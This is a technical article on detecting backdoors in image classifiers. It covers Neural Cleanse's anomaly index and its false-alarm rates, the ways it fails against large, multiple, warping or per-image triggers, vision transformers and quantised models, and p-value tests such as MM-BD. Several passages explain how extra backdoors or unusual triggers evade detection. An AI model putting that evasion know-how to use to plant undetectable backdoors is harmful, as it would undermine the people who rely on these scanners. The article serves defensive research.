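Backdoor research usually uses models with ten classes, for which the index is informative but noisy. Xiang and colleagues object that if one of K classes is the target, only K − 1 norms are left to compare with the smallest, which may make the result unreliable. For normally distributed data, the rescaled MAD of K values has a standard error of about 1.17/√K times the true standard deviation, or 37% of it for ten classes, 18% for 43 and 3% for 1,283.

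In the ten-class example, the MAD of 12.5 is the average of two distances, 12 and 13, from the classes with norms of 48 and 73. If the search had returned 52 and 68 for these two classes, the MAD would be 8 and the index 4.0. If it had returned 43 and 77, the MAD would be 17 and the index 1.9, below the threshold. In all three cases the smallest norm is 12 and the median is 60. Since the optimiser only approximates each minimum, shifts of four or five pixels in ordinary classes seem entirely possible, and they are enough to change whether this model passes.

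Iglewicz and Hoaglin measured the effect of this noise by simulation. They drew 10,000 normal samples of each size and computed the modified Z-score, which is 0.6745 times a value's distance from the median, divided by the MAD. Since 0.6745 is 1 / 1.4826, this equals the anomaly index, except that it counts large values as well as small ones. The table shows the cut-off at which 5% of samples contain at least one flagged value. The last column gives the cut-off that would produce the same rate if the true centre and standard deviation were known.

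| Values in the sample | Cut-off using the median and MAD | Cut-off with known centre and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 3.78 | 3.02 |
| 40 | 3.60 | 3.22 |

(Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe the 5% as a share of observations, but cut-offs this high only make sense as a share of samples.)

If the spread is known, the cut-off rises with the number of values because there are more chances for an extreme one. When the spread is estimated with the MAD, the cut-off falls over this range because the improvement in the estimate outweighs the extra chances. Noise in the MAD should therefore raise the false-alarm rate for ten normally distributed norms above the 21% calculated earlier. Xiang and colleagues observed similar or lower rates, possibly because skew in the norms had the opposite effect, but 25 models are too few to tell.

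### A stricter cut-off

Based on these simulations, Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend labelling a value a potential outlier when the absolute value of its score exceeds 3.5, and NIST repeats the recommendation. At this cut-off, slightly fewer than 10% of samples of ten values from a normal distribution contain a flagged value, and between 5% and 10% of samples of forty do. A test that flags only small values, as Neural Cleanse does, has a false-alarm rate closer to half these figures.

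For ordinary class counts, a threshold of 3.5 is a large improvement on 2, but it would miss the ten-class example, which has an index of 2.6, and only narrowly flag Wang and colleagues' sample traffic-sign model, at 3.65. Like 2, it also doesn't suit every number of classes. With 1,283 normal norms it would flag about a quarter of clean models, and with three classes a lower gap 5.2 times the upper one would be enough to trigger an alarm.

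Fixed cut-offs are still used. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) scores each class by combining the success rate of its reversed trigger with how easily the search converged. It then calculates how many standard deviations the highest score is from the mean and by default flags the model if the result is at least 2, whatever the dataset. If a tester has a small set of models known to be clean or backdoored, *CLIP-Inspector* recommends using them to choose the threshold instead, and applying that threshold only to models with the same number of classes.

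The right cut-off also depends on what happens after an alarm. Iglewicz and Hoaglin want a formal, conservative rule for discarding data, but accept much looser rules for choosing values to investigate. One of these is the boxplot rule, even though it flags at least one value in about 20% of normal samples of ten and 52% of normal samples of a hundred. By the same reasoning, an index above 2 is enough reason to repeat the search and inspect the reversed trigger, but not enough to reject a model.

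## When does the anomaly index miss a backdoor or flag a clean model?

The anomaly index works as intended only when five conditions hold:

- The backdoor has one target class, or only a few.
- The trigger is small and fixed, so that a mask and a pattern can describe it.
- The trigger works on images of every class.
- The clean classes are all hard to reach, and about equally hard.
- For every class, the optimiser finds a pattern close to the smallest one that works.

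### Large triggers

Wang and colleagues trained traffic-sign models with white squares of increasing size as triggers, from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%). The norm of the target class rose with the size of the square. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels (19% of the image), this norm was no longer distinct from those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube faces.

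These limits are larger than the theory predicts. A 14 by 14 square has a norm of 196, but in the sample traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues released, the index flagged a class only if its norm was below about 38. If the models in this experiment were similar, the search must have found patterns with about a fifth of the square's norm. That is plausible, because a network that has learned to react to a large white square will often react to part of it. For the PubFig faces, the reversed trigger had 30% of the original's norm.

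Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the norms of the clean classes. The harder those classes are to reach, the larger a trigger can be and still stand out, and they expect classes to be harder to reach when there are more of them. The results for faces fit this explanation, but those for traffic signs don't fit it well, because the limit on trigger size with 43 classes was almost the same as for digits, which have ten.

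The appearance of a patch seems to matter less than its size. When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the index still exceeded 2 in all four models they had trained. Using triangular or checkerboard patches on traffic signs made no difference either.

### Several target classes

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target class. The extra backdoors make the model easier to attack but can reduce the index, because each additional low norm lowers the median and increases the MAD.

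The earlier ten-class example had norms of 12, 40, 48, 55, 58, 62, 66, 73, 80 and 96, and an index of 2.6. Suppose the attacker also plants a backdoor in the class with a norm of 58, which lowers that norm to 12. The median falls from 60 to 58.5, the MAD rises from 12.5 to 16.5, and the index drops to 1.9, so the model passes. A third backdoor, in the class with a norm of 73, reduces the index to 1.2. If more than half the classes have backdoors, the median is the norm of a backdoored class.

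Wang and colleagues increased the number of target classes in their own models until the index failed:

| Model | Classes | Most target classes detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 24 | 37% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

The digit models tolerated more backdoors than the example does, presumably because their clean norms were less spread out.

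Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to avoid detection will plant few backdoors, but the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could all learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images. Only the YouTube model's average attack success rate began to fall, once more than 15.6% of its classes had a backdoor.

The trigger search still worked when the index failed. In the traffic-sign models, every backdoored class had a smaller norm than every clean class, and the reversed triggers looked like the attacker's. Wang and colleagues also backdoored all 43 classes, then retrained the model to correctly label images stamped with the reversed triggers, which cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A tester should therefore check the norms and reversed triggers as well as the index. Two separate groups of norms would be suspicious even if the index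 is 1.5, and so would a traffic-sign model in which a dozen pixels are enough to move images into any class.

When several triggers lead to the same target class, a single run of the search may not find them all. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine triggers for one class, each a white square in a different position, and a single run recovered only one. Finding one is enough for the index to flag the model, but repairing the model took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

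### Triggers that work on some classes only

The anomaly index can miss a backdoor whose trigger works only on stop signs. Such a trigger flips a small share of the images to the target class, so a search that has to flip 99% of them must find a trigger that also works on the rest. The norm for the target class can then exceed the size of the attacker's trigger and may look ordinary.

Wang and colleagues suggest running the search separately for each pair of source and target classes and looking for outliers among the pairs. This worked on a digit model with a backdoor for one pair, but one model is weak evidence. The pairwise search also has trouble with classes that look alike, such as the signs for speed limits of 30 and 80, because a small change may be enough to turn one into the other, with or without a backdoor. The ordinary search is less prone to this problem because its pattern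 must also work on dissimilar classes.

### Triggers that are not patches

Many triggers cover the whole image. An attacker can overlay a faint pattern, add a fake window reflection, apply a photo filter, or warp the picture slightly. These triggers undermine the size assumption for different reasons.

The anomaly index can miss a faint overlay even when the search reconstructs it correctly, because the overlay fits the formula that Neural Cleanse uses but has a large L1 norm. For example, a pattern at 20% opacity has a mask value of 0.2 at each of the 1,024 pixels of a small image, which adds up to about 205. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports that reflections also have a large L1 norm, although they look slight to a person.

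The formula cannot describe warping. A mask and a pattern can only move a pixel towards one fixed colour, but a warped pixel takes its colour from a nearby point in the same picture, so the change is different in every image. A photo filter causes a similar problem, since the new colour of each pixel depends on the old one. The triggered images share a style that no particular set of pixels carries, though the network may represent it clearly in its internal layers. Researchers call warps and filters used this way feature-space triggers.

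*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a newer detection method, includes an unusually broad test of these predictions. The test used 20 clean models and 20 models with each of five backdoors, in each of three network designs, all trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. There were therefore 60 models for each backdoor, and Neural Cleanse flagged 56 of those with a small patch, 34 with warping, and 9 with a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the image. It flagged none of the models in which the trigger pattern is different for every image. A pattern made for one image is not meant to work on another, so there is no common trigger for the search to find.

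Neural Cleanse is more likely to miss a trigger that violates its assumptions, but it still catches some. It flagged 59 of Xu and colleagues' 60 models with random noise blended in at 20%. The overlay's norm suggests it would miss them, and Qiu and colleagues write that a transparent trigger across the whole image easily defeats it. As with large squares, the networks probably also responded to a small part of the noise, which the search found. A similar shortcut may explain why Neural Cleanse caught more than half of the warping backdoors, even though it cannot represent warping.

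Neural Cleanse also flagged none of the 60 clean models. Xiang and colleagues had measured false-alarm rates of 4% to 28% on the same ten classes. If the true rate were 21%, the chance of no false alarms among 60 models would be less than one in a million. Xu and colleagues used a different implementation of the search, with its default settings, which may explain much of the difference.

### Searching inside the network

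Newer methods try to detect triggers that a mask over pixels cannot describe. FeatureRE searches for the trigger in the activations of an internal layer, assuming that the backdoor's activations point in a different direction from ordinary ones. Unicorn first learns a transformation of the image into another space and searches there. BTI-DBF separates the activations a model needs to label images correctly from the rest, then trains a generator to produce triggers that change only the rest.

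BAN (backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise) perturbs the model's weights instead of reconstructing a trigger. It multiplies each weight by 1 + δ, choosing the δ values within a small fixed limit to make the model as inaccurate as possible on clean images. A clean model's errors are then spread over many classes, but in a backdoored model these changes tend to activate the backdoor's neurons, so it misclassifies many images as the target class.

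The results of this step vary from run to run, so BAN adds a second step. It learns a mask that keeps the activations in the last internal layer needed for correct labels, then feeds the classifier only the activations the mask leaves out. If a large share of clean images receives the same wrong label, BAN flags the model. The decision does not depend on size, and BAN does not run a separate search for each class.

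The table shows how many of 60 models each method flagged. The first row therefore counts false alarms, and the others count detections.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF (corrected) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Small patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
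| Different pattern for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Fewer colours | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Unicorn detects unusual triggers better, but it also flags a third of the clean models. The three methods that came between Neural Cleanse and BAN also did worse than Neural Cleanse on both of the simpler triggers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumption that a backdoor is conspicuous in the internal layers. They tested the assumption by classifying images using only the activations that the mask leaves out. The average loss was 0.26 for a model with a patch backdoor and 2.34 for one with a warping backdoor, so the leftover activations in the patch model did little to cause misclassification.

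The original version of BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 models with a patch and none of 20 with faint noise. Its mask had no size penalty and tended to keep everything, which left nothing to examine. Xu and colleagues added a penalty, and the figures rose to 18 and 20. (The table shows this corrected version.)

BAN did best in this comparison, but its inventors ran the tests. Zero false alarms among 60 clean models is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The results are still a good reason to use more than one method, because some newer methods miss the triggers that Neural Cleanse finds most reliably.

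*BEAGLE* (2023) argues that reconstructing triggers becomes ineffective when the tester doesn't know what form the attack takes. It instead recovers the trigger from examples of triggered images and builds a scanner for that form of attack. This could help an organisation that has already caught an attack and wants to check its other models, but not a buyer with a single model and only clean images.

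### Clean classes that are easy to reach

A clean class has no planted shortcut, so the search looks for the smallest pattern that imitates the class. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that, on a CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse produced a trigger for "aeroplane" that worked almost perfectly, although no attacker had planted it. The trigger looked like an aeroplane. They connect such patterns with universal perturbations, which are small changes that make an untampered network mislabel most images. Neural Cleanse optimises the same kind of loss, so it will find these patterns wherever they exist.

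Clean models can have natural triggers, which nobody planted, and these can be very small. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined a clean copy of VGG16 from the PyTorch website. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made it assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A planted trigger they show in another ImageNet model covers 4.6% of the image, about five times as much, so no fixed limit on size would pass the clean model and flag the backdoored one.

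Tao and colleagues call such patterns "natural backdoors". They studied 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, and found at least one natural backdoor in each. They found 315 in total, of many different forms, and attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data. Existing scanners found at most 65.

Whether a natural pattern triggers an alarm depends on the model's other classes. If only one class has a very small pattern, the index will be high and the tester will suspect an attack that never took place. If many classes have one, none of them stands out, and a planted backdoor may not stand out either.

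*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* gives a general explanation for both false alarms and missed backdoors. A class with strong, distinctive features is easy to imitate, so it gets an extreme score even without a backdoor. A target class's score reflects both the trigger and the class's own features. When the trigger contributes little, for example because the attacker altered very few training images, other classes can match or exceed the target's score.

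The proposed remedy is to stop the search from using the class's own features. The method first learns which internal activations the model needs to recognise clean images of class t. It then adds a penalty to the loss that Neural Cleanse minimises:

cross-entropy + size penalty + λ · C(t)

Here C(t) is the average cosine similarity between the activations of a stamped image and the characteristic activations of class t, with negative values counted as zero. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) A trigger that looks like an aeroplane now gets a larger penalty when the search is testing "aeroplane". A planted white square should get only a small penalty, because it is unrelated to how the model recognises the target class.

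Suppose a linear classifier's weights for each clean class are a weighted sum of that class's training images, and its weights for the target class also include a triggered image from another class. If the search can use only directions at right angles to all of a class's clean images, the highest score it can reach is exactly zero for a clean class. For the target class it is positive, because part of the triggered image is not a combination of the clean images. A deep network is not linear, and the penalty only discourages the forbidden directions, so in practice the scores will separate the target class from clean classes less sharply.

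Lukas and Kerschbaum instead start by repairing the suspect model. They retrain it on a small set of trusted images, using a procedure designed to remove any backdoor and leave the model's other behavior unchanged. They then search for a pattern that makes the original model give the wrong label while the repaired one still gives the right label. A natural pattern usually fools both models, so the search excludes it. The score is the difference between the pattern's success rates on the two models, which is easier to interpret than a ratio of norms. If the backdoor survives the repair, its trigger will also fool both models, so the method can miss it.

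### Searches that stop at a poor solution

The optimiser improves a pattern in small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a much better pattern exists. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that this makes Neural Cleanse miss even patch backdoors of the kind it was designed to find.

A search that gets stuck can only overestimate the norm of the smallest pattern that works for a class. If this happens for the target class, it can hide the backdoor. A clean class can raise a false alarm if its own search succeeds while most of the others get stuck, because its norm then looks unusually small by comparison. A tester can check for stuck searches by repeating the search from several random starting points and keeping the smallest working pattern for each class.

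### Deeper networks

The index failed in most of the large networks that Qiu and colleagues tested, even with a trigger of the type it was designed for. They trained a clean and a backdoored model of four network designs, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The trigger was a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image, and all eight backdoors had success rates above 99%.

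Across eight pairs of clean and backdoored models, Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly only once, for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two traffic-sign pairs and neither in the other five. Overall, it flagged 3 of the 8 backdoored models and 2 of the 8 clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a backdoor.

The gap between the clean and backdoored models' anomaly indices narrowed as the networks got deeper, and the reversed triggers looked less like the attacker's and more like the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct.

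Depth can't be the whole explanation. One of the three designs Xu and colleagues tested has 121 layers, and for that design Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 models with a patch trigger and none of 20 clean ones. Their trigger was 3 by 3 pixels, a quarter of the area of Qiu and colleagues' triggers, which should make the target class stand out more. The two groups also used different implementations of the search. Qiu and colleagues tested only one model in each cell, so they can't separate the effect of depth from chance or from other differences between the four designs.

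Lukas and Kerschbaum report the opposite pattern. In their experiments, Neural Cleanse often detected backdoors in larger models but couldn't reconstruct the exact trigger. It often missed backdoors in smaller models, though its reconstructions were accurate when it succeeded. The smaller models had ten classes and the larger ones, trained for ImageNet, had 1,000, so the number of classes may matter more here than network size. The median and the MAD are far less noisy when computed from 1,000 norms than from ten.

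The anomaly index can identify the wrong class as the target even when a model has many classes. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports an experiment on a backdoored ImageNet model in which a non-target class had the highest anomaly score, 3.05.

### Vision transformers

Wang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and use self-attention to calculate how much each tile should influence the others.

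In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues (2023) planted a patch backdoor in six kinds of network (two convolutional, two pure transformer and two hybrid) and ran Neural Cleanse on each.

| Network | Type | Index, traffic signs | Index, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | Convolutional | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ConViT | Mixed | 2.21 | 2.21 |
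| Compact transformer | Mixed | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| DeiT | Transformer | Wrong class | 1.31 |
| ViT | Transformer | Wrong class | 1.71 |

The index missed the backdoor in both pure transformers on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, a clean class had the smallest norm in both models, but the differences were slight (0.73 against 0.79 in DeiT and 0.81 against 0.819 in ViT, with all norms below 1). Several successful detections were also narrow. Raj and colleagues give no indices for clean models, so it isn't clear how many clean models would have had an index above 2.

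In the six-layer network, the target class had a clearly lower norm than the other classes from early in the search. In the transformers, the search moved more slowly and several classes ended up with very low norms.

Raj and colleagues suspect that the index misses backdoors in ViT and DeiT because these networks process images in tiles. A trigger can fall across several tiles, and the network never handles pixels separately, whereas the search works pixel by pixel. As partial support, they compared the 1,000 neurons that respond most to the original trigger with the 1,000 that respond most to the reversed one. At the end of the search, the overlap was 61% in the six-layer network and 42% in ResNet-18, but only 19% in ViT and 21% in DeiT. However, a poor match between the triggers does not explain the misses, because the two mixed networks had similarly low overlaps of 19% and 24%, and the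 index still flagged them and identified the right class.

The test can also detect backdoors in transformers. *PASTA* (2026) reports an index of 7.05 for a small vision transformer with an ordinary patch backdoor, trained on a subset of ImageNet, which is higher than any value in Wang and colleagues' original experiment. With a warping backdoor, the index for the same kind of network was below 2. The type of trigger determined the outcome in that comparison, as it often did in convolutional networks. Together with Raj and colleagues' results, this suggests that the test's performance on transformers depends heavily on the model, its training and the search settings. A tester can't assume that a threshold or success rate measured on convolutional networks will apply to transformers.

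### Reduced numerical precision

Training programs usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. To save memory and time, many organisations round the weights to 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values, before putting a model to use. This rounding is called quantisation.

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five backdoor defences, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, before and after quantization. They used two backdoored ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs, each triggered by a white 3×3-pixel square. At 8-bit precision, none of the defences detected either backdoor, while the attack success rates stayed at 99.8% and 99.4%.

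At full precision, the five defences made only two detections in ten attempts, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four failed on both models, so the drop to zero detections is smaller than it sounds. Pandey and Ye tested no clean models.

Neural Cleanse found a norm of 215.6 for the target class in the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, where the median was 282.1. At 8-bit precision, it found a norm of exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye believe that rounding the weights creates flat regions and jumps in the loss, so the searches for all classes converge on the same poor solution, which still produces the required misclassification.

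That last part is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Rounding to 8 bits changed the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy and attack success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point each, so the two versions must label almost all images alike. A pattern of size 27.9 that worked on the 8-bit version should then also work on the original, where the typical class needed a pattern ten times as large.

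A simpler explanation is that the search received no usable gradients from the model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current software does not directly support calculating gradients for quantised models. The optimiser needs gradients to find changes that bring an image closer to a class. Without them, only the size penalty would still act on the mask, and it would shrink the mask equally for every class.

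Pandey and Ye's 4-bit experiment supports this reading. They rounded the weights much more coarsely, to 16 possible values, then converted them back and ran the model in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where gradients are available. Neural Cleanse again detected the backdoor on traffic signs. It failed on CIFAR-10, but there the rounding had cut the model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

The 8-bit result is therefore better evidence that the search failed than that rounding hid a backdoor. When all the norms are equal, the index is zero divided by zero. If a program reports this as a low score, the model passes even though the test did not work. Pandey and Ye recommend running the test before quantisation. A tester who has only the 8-bit model could first convert its weights back to 32-bit numbers, as in the 4-bit experiment, and check that the reversed triggers work.

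## Can a test be given a known false-alarm rate?

A p-value is meant to give a test a known false-alarm rate, which a fixed threshold on the anomaly index can't do. A tester who knows how the test statistic varies among clean models can compute p-values that, for clean models, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Flagging every model with a p-value below 0.05 then falsely flags 5% of clean models. How the statistic varies is hard to determine, and some tests estimate it from the suspect model's other classes, while others use additional models known to be clean.

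### A search for every pair of classes

Xiang and colleagues designed a test for triggers too faint for people to notice, including triggers that work on only one source class. The test runs a separate search for every ordered pair of classes, so a model with K classes needs K(K − 1) searches, or 90 for ten classes. For the pair "automobile to truck", for example, it looks for one small set of changes to pixel values, called a perturbation, that makes the model label at least 80% of automobile images as trucks.

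This search starts with a perturbation of zero, repeatedly adjusts it to raise the average probability of "truck", and stops once 80% of the images have flipped. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it uses no mask or size penalty. Stopping early keeps the perturbation small, though not necessarily as small as possible. Its size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

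Ninety searches take no longer than Neural Cleanse's ten, because each uses images from one class instead of nine. The average time per model was 698 seconds, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse on the same kind of machine.

### From ninety sizes to one p-value

The test statistic for each pair is the reciprocal of the perturbation's size. A backdoored pair's perturbation has a size close to zero, where it can't stand out much, but the reciprocal is far out in the upper tail. For example, sizes of 1.25 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 10.

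Xiang and colleagues then estimate how the reciprocals of clean pairs vary by fitting a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. They leave the K − 1 largest reciprocals out of the fit because a backdoor with one target class can affect at most K − 1 pairs, one for each possible source class. For a ten-class model, this leaves 81 values.

If the model is clean, however, the nine excluded values are ordinary, and a curve fitted as if they didn't exist would have too short a tail. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by fitting a conditional distribution. They choose the Gamma curve whose shape below the cut-off best matches the remaining 81 values, without assuming how many clean values lie above the cut-off. They then use the fitted curve to estimate the upper tail.

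Let G(r) be the fitted probability that the reciprocal of a clean pair is at most r, and let r_max be the largest reciprocal in the model. If the pairs are independent, the probability that all of them are at most r_max is G(r_max) multiplied by itself once per pair. The p-value is therefore

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

This is called an order-statistic p-value because it concerns the largest of several values. Suppose the most suspicious of the 90 pairs in a ten-class model has a tail probability of 0.001, meaning that a single clean pair would look this extreme once in a thousand draws. Then p = 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, which is too high for an alarm at the 5% level. An alarm would require a tail probability below about 0.00057. The exponent adjusts for the number of classes, which the anomaly index does not do.

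### Classes that the model already confuses

A clean model may mislabel some automobiles as trucks without any perturbation. The search for that pair then starts partway to its 80% goal and can end with a suspiciously small perturbation.

Xiang and colleagues offer an optional correction. During the search, the program records the perturbation's size and the share of images labelled "truck" at each step. It then fits a cubic curve that passes through zero, adding to every recorded size the constant that gives the best fit. This constant estimates the perturbation size that would have caused the initial confusion, and the program adds it to the final size. If the search ended at 0.7 and the constant is 0.2, the corrected size is 0.9.

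The correction relies on the model's errors on clean images. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't help when two classes look alike but the model rarely confuses them.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xiang and colleagues compared their test with Neural Cleanse on the same 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks as before and on 75 backdoored ones, 25 with each of three backdoors. One backdoor changed four pixels in images of automobiles to make the network classify them as trucks. The other two added a faint chessboard pattern to the whole image, one for automobiles only and the other for all nine non-target classes. Attack success rates averaged at least 97% in every group. The tester had 100 clean images per class and used a threshold of 0.05.

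The table shows the share of models that each test classified correctly. The last column shows the results of the p-value test rerun with the Gamma curve fitted to all 90 reciprocals.

| Group of 25 models | Neural Cleanse | p-value test | p-value test, fitted to all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 36% | 92% | 48% |
| Chessboard, one source class | 16% | 92% | 44% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 100% | 100% | 52% |
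| Clean | 84% | 100% | 100% |

A detection counted only if the test named the right target class, and the p-value test also had to name a correct source class. Without the source-class requirement, the p-value test detected every model in the second group. The trigger also worked on the source classes it named wrongly, with success rates above 88%.

As expected, Neural Cleanse missed most of the backdoors with one source class. When the chessboard pattern worked on all nine other classes, both tests detected the backdoor in every model. The tests search for different kinds of change, group the classes differently and use different decision rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the p-value contributed.

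The searches are identical, so the last column isolates the effect of one part of the decision rule. Including the backdoored pairs in the fit stretches the tail of the null distribution, and the test then misses about half of the backdoors.

The difference on clean models is less certain. The tests disagreed on four of these models, and the p-value test was correct on all four. If both tests had the same false-alarm rate, this would happen one time in sixteen.

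The attacker's trigger doesn't have to be small for this test to work. Xiang and colleagues trained another 25 models with a chessboard trigger six times as strong. Its norm was 1.2, close to the average of 1.24 for perturbations of clean pairs. The test still detected all 25, because the search found fainter chessboards, with a norm of about 0.10, that also activated the backdoor.

The form of the trigger matters more, because the search for added perturbations fails when a patch replaces part of the image. A second version of the test, which perturbs the output of the network's first layer, detects such patches. It also detected 88%, 100% and 100% of the models in the three backdoored groups, again without false alarms.

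### Does a threshold of 0.05 give 5% false alarms?

The original experiment suggests a false-alarm rate below 5%. Xiang and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.2, which should flag about five of the 25 clean models. The main version of the test flagged none, which would happen less than once in 200 repetitions if the p-values were accurate. They explain that clean models have fewer large reciprocals than the Gamma curve predicts. The test therefore raises fewer false alarms than its threshold implies, at least for these networks.

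A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *MM-BD* (2022), a paper from the same research group about a newer test, Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran the pairwise test on 30 clean CIFAR-10 models of a different network design. It flagged seven of them, or 23%. They give the test's significance level as 5%. If that were the true rate, seven or more false alarms would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments. But they also say that they adjusted the thresholds of some competing tests to improve performance, so the comparison may not be exact.

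One possible cause is the shape of the tail. To raise an alarm, the test has to estimate a probability of about one in 1,750 from 81 values, so the result depends on which distribution it assumes. Suppose the null distribution's standard deviation is half its mean, and the largest reciprocal is 3.5 times that mean. A Gamma distribution gives a p-value of 4.2%, whereas a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 16%. Eighty-one values are too few to tell the two apart reliably. Theory doesn't determine the choice either, since Xiang and colleagues mention the exponential and inverse Gaussian distributions as alternatives.

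The pairs are also not independent. If trucks are easy to imitate, all nine pairs that lead to "truck" will tend to have small perturbations. In the extreme case where the nine pairs leading to each class always have equal reciprocals, there are only ten independent values. The p-value in the earlier example should then be 1 − 0.999^10, or 1.0%, instead of 8.6%. Ignoring this kind of dependence makes false alarms rarer. But dependent values also contain less information about the null distribution, so the fitted curve is less reliable. Errors in the curve can raise or lower the false-alarm rate.

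### The maximum margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues' own test, MM-BD, uses the model's logits instead of looking for a trigger. Logits are the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. For each class, an optimiser starts from 30 random-noise images and adjusts their pixels to make the margin as large as possible. The largest margin it reaches is the class's statistic. The test needs the model's weights but no clean images.

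A backdoor is expected to give one class an unusually large maximum margin. Ordinary images of a class such as birds vary in species, pose and lighting, but a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned training image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that labels every training image with a margin of at least τ. A clean image from the source class scores at least τ higher for its own class than for the target class. With the trigger added, it must score at least τ higher for the target class. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary image. This is a reason to expect a large margin, but it may not stand out, because a clean class's maximum margin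 can also be far above the guaranteed minimum.

On CIFAR-10, Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested five triggers, each with either one or nine source classes, and trained 30 models for each combination. MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class in 77% to 100% of the models in each group, while Neural Cleanse detected 33% to 100%. MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. In smaller trials, MM-BD also detected 10 of 10 models with a warping trigger and 8 of 10 with a trigger pattern that differed for every image.

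### A null distribution fitted to nine values

MM-BD converts the margins into a p-value much as the pairwise test does. It sets aside the largest margin, fits a Gamma distribution H to the other K − 1, and calculates

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where r_max is now the largest margin. A ten-class model leaves only nine values for the fit. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured the error rates on their CIFAR-10 models at four thresholds:

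| Threshold | Measured false-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 2% | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 82.3% |

In this table, only the 0.5% threshold keeps the measured false-alarm rate below 5%. Finding that threshold required a collection of clean models, so a tester with one model couldn't have found it.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues blame an inaccurate null distribution. Part of the inaccuracy comes from fitting the distribution without the largest margin. In a clean model, the nine smallest of ten margins are less spread out than margins in general, so a curve fitted to them has too short a tail. The pairwise test corrects for this with its conditional fit, but Wang, Xiang and colleagues describe no such correction for MM-BD.

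The effect can be calculated exactly for a simple case. Suppose a clean model's margins are independent and exponentially distributed, and the tester knows this and only has to estimate the mean. If the tester estimates it from all the margins except the largest and applies the formula above, a 5% threshold flags about 17% of clean ten-class models and about 7% of clean 100-class models. Real margins needn't be exponential, but the example shows that the false-alarm rate can be three times the intended rate even when the tester has chosen the right family of distributions.

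MM-BD's results on other data are broadly consistent with this. It flagged none of 30 clean models with 100 classes and none of 10 with 200 classes. But it flagged 3 of 30 traffic-sign models, despite their 43 classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven number of training images per sign. They trained clean CIFAR-10 models with extra truck images and found that severe imbalance caused false alarms but moderate imbalance did not.

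Better estimation wouldn't remove these alarms. The p-value measures how unusual one class is compared with the rest of the model, and honest training can make a class unusual. In another experiment, Wang, Xiang and colleagues deliberately trained a clean model to have a large margin for one class, and its p-value was about one in 80 billion. (They point out that an honest trainer would have no reason to do this.)

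The method also fails when every class is the target of some backdoor, because the model has no clean class from which to estimate the null distribution. The margins still separated ten such models from ten clean ones very well, but only with a threshold based on outside information.

### Newer statistics with the same kind of threshold

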